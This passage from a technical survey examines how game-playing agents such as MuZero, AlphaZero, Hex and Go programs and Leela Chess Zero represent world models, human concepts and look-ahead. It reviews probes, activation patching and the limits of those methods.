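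The measurement also has two limits. It compares unrolled values with the network's values for real positions, so perfect cancellation would only restore the network's own value estimates, which may be wrong. And it follows only moves from games that the agent played, whereas a search also examines moves that the agent rarely plays and gives extra visits to those that the model overrates.

### Policies unlike those in the training data

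He and colleagues tested the model on such moves. They trained 30 MuZero agents each on CartPole and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards predicted by the model with the rewards the real environment gave:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u^k_t\right|$$

In this formula, $r$ is the real reward and $u$ is the predicted one. For action sequences the agent would choose, the error was close to zero over one or two steps and grew steadily up to the number of steps unrolled in training. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that supplied its data.

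Jinke He and colleagues tested agents' learned models on every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole and of four actions in two other games. The models' errors were larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, the early models misjudged those policies badly. If an agent's model does not predict that a better policy earns more reward, the agent cannot discover that policy by searching longer in the model.

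To see how much this matters for planning, He and colleagues replaced the network's policy with equal probabilities for all actions and its value with random play inside the model, then ran the search in either the learned model or the real environment. In the learned model, this unguided search worked to some extent in CartPole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy, search in the learned model improved on the policy alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the real environment did. In Breakout, search in the learned model brought no improvement.

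This suggests that the policy does more in MuZero than in AlphaZero, where it saves time by directing the search towards promising moves. In MuZero it also keeps the search among moves that the model's training data covers. He and colleagues confirmed in CartPole that simulations guided by the policy had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. This result qualifies the claim that planning corrects errors, since part of the correction comes from avoiding places where errors are large. Explanations drawn from the search can also mislead, because a line that appears to refute an unusual move in the learned model may not exist in the real game.

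He et al. used simple environments, and their free search tests the learned model more harshly than MuZero's normal operation does. Results may well differ in Go, because MuZero plays Go better when given far more search than it had in training.

### Models that predict observations

Many other agents learn a world model, which is trained partly to predict future observations or latent states. Compared with MuZero's training, this more strongly encourages the model to represent the objects in a scene. However, some of these agents don't search, so findings about them aren't direct evidence about how an agent plans when it chooses an action.

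| System | What the model learns to predict | How the agent chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rewards, policies and values | Tree search through latent states |
| TD-MPC2 | Latent states, rewards and values | Search over sequences of actions |
| LeWM | Latent states | Search over sequences of actions |
| DreamerV3 | Observations and rewards, by way of a latent state | Learned policy, without search |
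| DIAMOND | Video frames | Learned policy, without search |
| IRIS | Video frames, coded as 16 symbols each | Learned policy, without search |

The three agents without search train their policies on experience generated by their models. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND produces a frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang fitted linear probes to predict object positions from the activations for 10,000 frames per game, using true positions read from the Atari's memory. The scores below are $R^2$ values for Breakout, from the best layer of each network. A score of 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average.

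| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score reveal nothing about the models, because a probe can read both straight from the pixels. The ball results are more informative, but IRIS's image encoder alone reached 0.83 for the horizontal position, so the transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02. The probe mostly found what the encoder extracts from a single frame, and it did not test whether the model predicts where the ball will go.

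Zhang also intervened on IRIS, though not on DIAMOND, by shifting one layer's activations along the direction the probe had found. Larger shifts changed the predicted symbols more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses the representation. But a larger disturbance in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the prediction changed. A stronger test would shift the represented ball to the left and check whether the ball moves left in the predicted frame.

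DreamerV3's latent state combines a recurrent memory, which carries information from step to step, with a random component. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) searched for the smallest part of the network that can store information and act on it. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters retained full performance on the task, and editing them changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of attempts on average. These edits provide better causal evidence than a probe because they test what the agent does. However, the subnetworks are only known to be sufficient for acting well, and an agent can act well with a model that predicts poorly.

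### Good play with a poor model

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, demonstrated this with five agents that learn from generated experience, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND. They froze each trained world model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and then tested that policy in real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The original DIAMOND agent scored 19.7, while the new policy scored −9.6. For DreamerV3, the original agent scored −5.5 and the new policy −20.9. In sequences the models generated, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in DIAMOND's the paddle also vanished. Zhang's probes had read the ball's position in Pong from a DIAMOND model with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so accurate information about the present frame evidently does not guarantee sound predictions.

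One explanation is that the original policy and model learn together. The model then only has to be accurate near the situations the current policy produces, and new real data keep correcting it. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but another agent did not, so joint learning explains only part of the effect. Similarly, MuZero's model was most reliable for the agent's own current policy.

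Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, proposed a direct measure of the problem in October 2026. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions, a different use of the word from a faithful explanation. In MuZero's notation, the first is

$$g(h(s),a)=h(T(s,a))$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the real state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the real step happen and encoding what follows, so the two paths in the MountainCar plots would have to coincide. The second condition is that different real states always have different latent states. Value equivalence demands neither, and a model that merges situations of equal value would be unfaithful in this sense and still suitable for its purpose.

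They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency, the $R^2$ between the latent states the model predicts when unrolled along a recorded sequence of actions and the latent states encoded from the real observations. They also show why probes cannot replace this measure. When they planned with CartPole's true simulator and added noise to its transitions, a probe could still read every state perfectly while the agent's reward fell.

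One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not MuZero, on three simple control tasks. None of the models was faithful when it learned from images. In the CartPole task, the agent had to swing the pole up as well as balance it. TD-MPC2 solved this task from both the exact physical state and images, although its consistency after ten steps was 97.4% from the state and only 29.6% from images. LeWM, which is trained without rewards, reached 96.7% consistency from images but failed the task, with a reward of 151 compared with 757 from the physical state. Swinging up the pole takes far longer than ten steps, so good short predictions were not enough for a planner with no learned policy or value.

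The comparison slightly favors LeWM, because the test sequences came from the same random policy as half of its training data, whereas TD-MPC2 had learned from its own behavior. This cannot explain all of TD-MPC2's drop, since the version given the physical state did well on the same random actions. Much of the difficulty came from velocity, which a single image does not show. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities along with the images, TD-MPC2's consistency rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward hardly changed.

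## Do self-taught networks represent human concepts?

The search tree cannot explain the network's own estimates. These would be easier to explain if the network's activations represented concepts that players already talk about, such as a pinned piece or an exposed king, but self-play training does not require this. Researchers look for such concepts by fitting a linear probe for each one.

### Fitting and checking a probe

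The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers collect positions and label each one with the concept. A program can compute the label, or a person can assign it.
2. They run the positions through the network and record the activations of every layer. They repeat this for checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training.
3. For each layer and checkpoint, they fit a linear function that predicts the label from the activations.
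4. They measure its accuracy on held-out positions, which played no part in the fitting.
5. They fit the same kind of probe to a control, such as the raw board or an untrained network with random parameters, and compare the results.

If the concept has a numerical value $y_i$ in position $i$, the third step chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that achieve

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i+b-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

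Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the layer's activations for position $i$, and $N$ is the number of positions. The last term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty makes the regression sparse by pushing most weights to exactly zero. A layer of AlphaZero's chess network produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers per position, and a probe that used all of them could fit chance patterns in the training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers use logistic regression, which predicts a probability instead of a quantity.

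The control matters because a probe can read some concepts straight from the input, as it could the paddle's position in Breakout. AlphaZero's input marks with ones and zeros which piece stands on which square, so a linear probe can compute the material balance from the raw board by giving each pawn a weight of 1, each knight or bishop 3, each rook 5 and each queen 9, with minus signs for the opponent's pieces. A linear function of the board generally cannot detect whether a king is in check, because that depends on how the pieces stand relative to one another and on which squares between them are empty. But even an untrained network mixes the squares together, and some of its random mixtures may help a probe. Training can therefore be credited only with an advantage over both the raw input and the untrained network.

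### AlphaZero's chess concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed AlphaZero's network for chess concepts at every layer and at checkpoints throughout training. They took many of these concepts from Stockfish 8, which still used a hand-written evaluation, divided into parts such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They wrote short programs to label further concepts, such as whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, and whether it faces checkmate on the next move. They took the positions from an archive of human games.

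Plotting accuracy against both layer and training time shows when each concept becomes readable and how deep in the network. Many concepts became much easier to read during the first tens of thousands of training steps, out of about a million. The depth varied by concept, with check easiest to read in the higher layers, further from the input, while the score for material imbalance was readable lower down.

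No probe reproduced Stockfish's total score exactly at any layer. McGrath and colleagues found that the positions with the largest errors often had a queen open to immediate capture. Stockfish's static evaluation counts such a queen as if it were safe, because Stockfish handles captures through search. AlphaZero's network is trained to predict the outcome of the game, so training would favor discounting a queen that is about to be captured. A probe for a concept can therefore fail because the human label describes the position poorly, even when the network encodes the relevant information.

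To follow how the network came to value the pieces, the team predicted its value output from piece counts alone:

$$\hat v=\tanh\Big(\sum_{j} w_j d_j\Big)$$

In this formula, $d_j$ is the difference between the two sides' numbers of pieces of type $j$, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. Over training, these values settled close to those beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. When the team used Stockfish's concepts as predictors instead, material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility gained importance later. Unlike probes of the network's activations, these regressions relate concepts to its output, but they still measure only correlation, so a network could produce values that fit the formula without ever adding up pieces.

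AlphaZero's opening preferences developed in a different order from those of human players. In the earliest recorded games, most players began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and alternatives spread over the following centuries. AlphaZero's policy started with nearly equal probabilities for all first moves and then narrowed to a few. The network acquired most basic opening knowledge in a short period after learning the piece values, then refined it over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Separate training runs sometimes ended with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, one run favoured the Berlin Defence and another the older reply of advancing the rook's pawn. A description of one network's opening style may therefore not apply to another trained in the same way.

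Kramnik studied games between checkpoints saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. He judged that the earliest version evaluated material only crudely and that the version at 32,000 steps beat it largely by valuing pieces better. By 64,000 steps the program evaluated king safety better in unbalanced positions, and by 128,000 it predicted more accurately which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's qualitative judgement, but it agrees with the regressions, which were based on the network's output rather than the games and also found that material was learned before king safety.

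### Hex: can the program use what it represents?

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses, so *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play to study an open AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, White tries to connect the left and right, and one of them always succeeds.

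Hex players know many patterns that guarantee or prevent a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other to connect the stones. Lovering and colleagues chose seven such patterns as positive concepts, along with two negative concepts, which identify cells not worth filling. For example, a dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it.

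They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. Boards without the concept had the same number of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. Their control differed from the two above. They moved every cell of every board to a new place, using the same rearrangement throughout, and fitted a probe to the network's activations for these scrambled boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but cells that were neighbours no longer are, so the patterns mean nothing in Hex. Selectivity, the difference in probe accuracy between the real and scrambled boards, was high for most of the positive concepts and lower for the negative ones.

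In the behavioural tests, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, and only the move that the concept prescribes prevents it. A program wins if it plays the expected moves and loses otherwise. This threat is necessary because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position that the program was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. In a test without the threat, those extra moves would look like ignorance of the concept.

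By the end of training, the program could use all the positive concepts to win, but it did worse with the negative ones. In about 25% of the tests of negative concepts, it filled a dead cell, which is a cell that could not affect the game. A wasted move makes no difference once the result is settled, so training does little to make the network encode dead cells well. People who hope to learn from such a program may find that it has not learned some ideas that they can prove and would find useful.

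The researchers also asked whether concepts emerge first in search or in the network. The network might learn to represent bridges through its value output and so guide the search towards them, or the search might find the right moves and training might then transfer them to the network. The results suggest that search comes first. The full program with MCTS began to pass the tests earlier in training than the policy alone, and test performance began to improve before probe accuracy did. This is what one would expect when a network is trained to predict search results.

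The evidence for this order is limited in two ways. Lovering and colleagues dated the start of learning by a 5% improvement over the baseline, but a 5% gain in a pass rate is not the same amount of learning as a 5% gain in a probe's accuracy. The behavioural tests also cover only positions where a win is close. In those positions, search can reach the end of the game and get the result from the rules, without needing the network to recognise a pattern. Search may not give the same early advantage on concepts whose benefit comes 20 moves later.

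Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term when the pattern already connects to the player's edges, so that using it wins the game, and long-term when the pattern is isolated on the board. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers, including in smaller networks. Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. A short-term bridge may appear close to the layer that outputs the policy because it bears directly on the next move. It may also need more layers to compute, because the network has to follow a chain across the whole board. They see the same division in the chess results, where check is short-term and material imbalance is long-term.

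### Go concepts from players' comments

Many ideas that Go players use, such as *shape* (how efficiently a group of stones is arranged) and *sente* (having the initiative), lack the exact definition that a Hex bridge has. Nobody has written a program that labels these two reliably. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from written comments instead. They collected about 10,000 games from a volunteer teaching project in which stronger players had reviewed weaker players' games. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contained 458,182 comments.

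The researchers studied two networks: ELF OpenGo, an open program that learned from self-play as AlphaGo Zero did, and a weaker network trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games. For each of 30 common Go terms, they fitted a probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term. They did the same for 60 ordinary English words as a control. Each score below is the probability that the probe rates a random position whose comment contains the word higher than one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

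| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Opponents | Ordinary word, used as a control | 0.85 | 0.89 |

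Go terms were significantly more predictable than ordinary words overall, but the control word "opponents" scored higher than nearly every Go term, probably because reviewers use it together with certain Go concepts. The probes predict what a reviewer would mention, which is only loosely related to what is on the board. Reviewers leave out an atari that both players can see and discuss moves that nobody played. Low scores for *sente* and *shape* may reflect this noise more than gaps in what the network represents. High scores can also mislead, since a probe could achieve much of the score of about 0.85 for *fuseki* (the opening) by checking whether the board is nearly empty.

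Tomlin and colleagues also used hand-written rules to label four patterns: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. Probes detected these patterns far more accurately than the terms, with averages of 0.98 and 0.70 respectively for the self-play network. The patterns were easiest to detect in the early layers and the terms in later ones. The layers tested included the raw board, so the network had evidently made the terms easier to detect than they were in the input. The team also used an untrained network as a control for the terms, but only for the imitation network, not the self-play one.

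The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across words, although one network had learned from recorded games and the other from self-play. Any network that plays Go well may come to represent similar things. Or the correlation may mostly reflect the labels, since a word that reviewers use consistently is easier to predict from any network.

### Chess without memorised openings

Chess concepts usually appear in familiar positions. A knight outpost, for example, is a square deep in enemy territory where pawns cannot drive the knight away, and it tends to arise from certain openings on certain squares. A probe for outposts might therefore recognise the opening instead. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces and so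 makes memorised openings useless.

Players rated above 2200 chose and labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. For standard chess, the researchers used an existing collection of labelled test positions. They fitted probes on the standard positions, then measured accuracy, in percent, on other standard positions and on the Chess960 positions. For the sparse probe, they searched for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it.

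| Concept | Sparse probe, standard | Sparse probe, Chess960 | Logistic probe, standard | Logistic probe, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
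| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

Accuracy fell for every concept. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. Their own figures, including those for a third type of probe, show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. The sparse probe kept most of its above-chance accuracy, which looks more like partial generalisation than memorisation.

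The drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 positions may not come from the network. The two sets of positions had different sources and different annotators, and a probe can learn patterns in the first set that do not hold in the second. Fitting the probes on Chess960 positions alone did not restore the accuracy, but that test was bound to be difficult because the probes had 1,024 activations as inputs and only 40 examples of each concept.

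The study also found that accuracy in detecting concepts fell from around 80% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger play goes with representations that are less like human concepts. In the Go study, however, players' terms became easier to detect in deeper layers, and in Hex the layer where a concept was easiest to detect depended on how soon the concept mattered. The chess result may partly reflect the set-up, because the network's input included its chosen move as well as the board. A probe could partly recognise a concept such as "advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn" from the move itself, which is most accessible near the input. A probe on the raw input would have measured this effect, but the study reports neither this control nor one on an untrained network.

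The network it tested was also not self-taught. Ruoss and colleagues had trained this 270-million-parameter transformer to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations, and it plays without search. Its rating is about 2750 in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960. AlphaZero's concepts might carry over to Chess960 better or worse. The Chess960 positions would be a useful test for the self-taught Leela Chess Zero.

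### Objections to probes

The most serious objection is that a concept a probe can detect may play no part in the network's choice of move. Many game-playing networks, including AlphaZero's, add each layer's result to what the previous layer passed on, so information about the board can travel through the network without affecting the output. The behavioural tests in Hex answer this objection only in part, because they show that the program can act on a concept but not that it does so through the representation the probe found. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplays a bridge on the boards where the probe fails to detect one, and they name causal work as the next step. An intervention could, for example, erase the bridge from the activations. Research on look-ahead, which probes for future moves instead of concepts, uses such interventions.

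Results also depend on the positions used to fit the probe. In human games, the player with more mobile pieces is usually winning, so a probe for mobility can score well by detecting the network's estimate of who is winning. Such a probe would fail on positions where a player has mobile pieces but is losing. Researchers can construct positions in which the two properties vary separately, as the Hex team did by scattering the stones of a pattern. But constructed positions can differ from any in the network's self-play games, so its activations on them may not be typical. Human games have a milder form of the same problem, since AlphaZero did not train on them.

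A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. A linear probe misses a concept that the activations encode nonlinearly. A more powerful probe might find the concept, but it might also compute it from the board information that the layer still holds. More powerful probes are not always more accurate, either. The third probe in the Chess960 study was a small neural network that received all the activations that the other two used, plus many more, yet it scored only 57–67% on standard chess, compared with 71–86% for the others. The activations contained the information, so the shortfall came from the probe.

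A probe needs labels, so it can only test for concepts that people have already named. Finding 100 human concepts in a network would not show what fraction of its knowledge they make up. The regressions on AlphaZero's value give a rough idea of where to look for unnamed concepts, because any part of the value that human concepts fail to predict could come from them. It could equally come from familiar concepts combined in ways that a simple formula misses, or from the network's mistakes. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without starting from human labels.

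## Does a chess network look ahead before any search?

Leela Chess Zero's network, like AlphaZero's, can play without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot playing this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is far better than most amateurs, though below the best human players. People and traditional engines play this well by working through future moves, whereas the network chooses a move in a single forward pass through its layers.

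Pattern recognition might explain this strength. The network could have learned, for example, that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed. Or it might look ahead by representing particular moves it is likely to make later and using them to choose its current move.

Strong play could come from look-ahead or from memorised patterns. If the network looks ahead, a probe should find later moves in its activations, and disturbing the representation of a later move should change its choice of the current one. The same mechanism should also work in many kinds of position, whereas a memorised pattern works only in positions that match it. To count as search, the network would also have to compare several lines of play.

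### Replacing activations one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network is a transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board, rather than pieces of text as in a language model. Each square has its own list of 768 activations, which every layer updates. Squares exchange information through attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves at the squares where they start and end.

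Their main method was activation patching, a causal intervention with four steps.

1. They run the network on the original position and record the probability $p$ of the best move.
2. They make a small change to the board that spoils this move, run the network on the corrupted board and save its activations.
3. They run the original position again, but at one square in one layer they substitute the saved activations. The remaining layers then continue as usual.
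4. They measure how far the best move's log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, have fallen.

A large fall means that the replaced activations held information that the network needed.

In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The corrupted board differs at h6, between h4 and Black's king, where a pawn would block the mate.

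In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the late layers, the most important square is g6, whose activations the network uses to score the knight move. In the middle layers, it is h4. This result is more revealing because both boards have the same contents on h4, so the difference in its activations comes from the network's own computation. The network also needs the information on h4 to choose the knight move, although no piece goes there until White's next turn.

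### Three lines of evidence

To see whether this pattern was general, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that met three conditions:

- A much smaller Leela network gives none of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%.
- The full network gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there is one clear continuation to look for.

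They chose the corrupted boards in a similar way. Each change had to lower the full network's probability for the best move to below 10% while hardly affecting the small network. The tests therefore focus on whatever makes the full network better than the small one.

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. Those maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

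The second line of evidence comes from patching each attention head in turn. This singled out L12H12, a head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of the 64 squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less than this, so it is at most one of several routes for the information.

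Another 78 of the network's 360 heads link squares along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked the information they take from that move's target square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose solution runs beyond the third move. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The piece has not yet reached the target square on the board, so the heads appear to help the network work out what the piece would do from there.

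For the third line of evidence, they fitted a probe that predicts the third move's target square $t_3$ from the first move's target square $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_y$ holds the activations at square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices the probe learns. Unlike a linear probe, this probe multiplies the activations of two squares, much as an attention head does when it computes a weight. After layer 12 its accuracy was 92%, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

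The probe and the interventions support each other, but they were separate experiments. In Filan's podcast interview *38.3* (2024), Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms play, but that other changes of similar size do too. The team had not shown that adding a direction makes the network prepare a different future move, which would be much stronger evidence. Jenner also said that some of the filtered puzzles show no effect at all, so the averages combine puzzles with large effects and puzzles with none.

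### How far ahead, and how many lines?

Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land, using one digit per move and repeating a digit when a later move lands on the same square. The worked puzzle is a 112 because White's knight lands on a square, Black captures it there, and the rook then moves to a different square. The effect of patching the last target square depended on the final three digits.

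| Landing squares of the last three moves | Three-move code | Five-move code | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply captures the piece just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player lands on the square of the opponent's reply | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The same ordering at two depths suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of storing a separate rule for each depth. L12H12 is consistent with this, because in some five-move puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's target square directly to the first move's. But the mechanism is far from universal. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles and when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines without checkmate. In the 122 and 123 puzzles, no single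 head stood out.

Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, since patching its target square had a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, although that move's importance varies a lot between types of puzzle.

Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the target squares of those moves had no clear direct effect. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same result for the second move, the opponent's reply, and offered two possible explanations. The reply may be obvious in these positions. Alternatively, an intervention that hides the opponent's best reply would not make the player's first move look worse, so the probability of that first move should not fall.

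To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and each followed by a predictable continuation. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to represent both continuations, and each affects the choice. But a policy's probabilities always add up to one, so lowering one move's probability automatically raises its rival's. The result could therefore arise without a separate step in which the network compares the two lines. The four reported groups of puzzles were also small, with only 36 to 111 examples each.

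Jenner described to Filan an unpublished, more direct test of whether the network compares alternative lines. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmating sequence, disturbing one left the network's value estimate high. Disturbing both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if the network takes the better of two lines. The team did not find a way to run this test on many puzzles.

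### Solutions that the network finds and then loses

The main tests used only puzzles that Leela's network solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined some that it gets wrong. They used the logit lens to read a policy after each layer of the same network, cancelling the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations through the normal policy output. These policies play recognisable chess and get stronger with depth, from a rating of 351 for the bare input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network.

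In many puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The network can find the rest of the solution once the first move has been played, since the filter required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

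An intermediate layer might find the solution by luck, since there are 15 readouts before the final one and a layer that favours captures and checks will often propose the right sacrifice because of that preference alone. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. If look-ahead had failed on these puzzles, the later moves of the solution should have been missing from the activations or had no effect, whereas they should still have been present and had an effect if something had overridden look-ahead.

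The results favoured the override explanation. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, about the same share as before. The probe's accuracy was 79% on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of this gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

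These are averages, so they do not show that look-ahead found the solution in every forgotten puzzle. A more direct test used the puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the one weight displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. In those puzzles, the intermediate solution depended on information about a later move.

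Each layer first exchanges information between squares through attention and then processes each square separately in a feed-forward step. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step overturned it. The lost solutions involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they calculated how much each layer's policy tends to improve a property of the position:

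$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the policy after layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s_m$ is the position after that move, and $c$ is one of Stockfish 8's hand-written scores, such as king safety. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

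The researchers then shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer in a direction that reduces the network's response to the opponent's threats. The shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random directions produced.

Shifting the network towards aggression let it solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the output, but weaker evidence that the shift uncovered solutions the network had already computed. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so a more aggressive network should do better whether or not it has computed the winning line.

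When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move, not to override it. They think such positions probably never occurred in training and that the network applied a preference that usually works. In normal use, a long enough search recovers the solution, but it needs more simulations than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles the network already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

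Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism in a forgotten puzzle would still have predicted the wrong move, so a faithful explanation of the network's choice also has to cover whatever competes with look-ahead.

### Pattern recognition, look-ahead or search?

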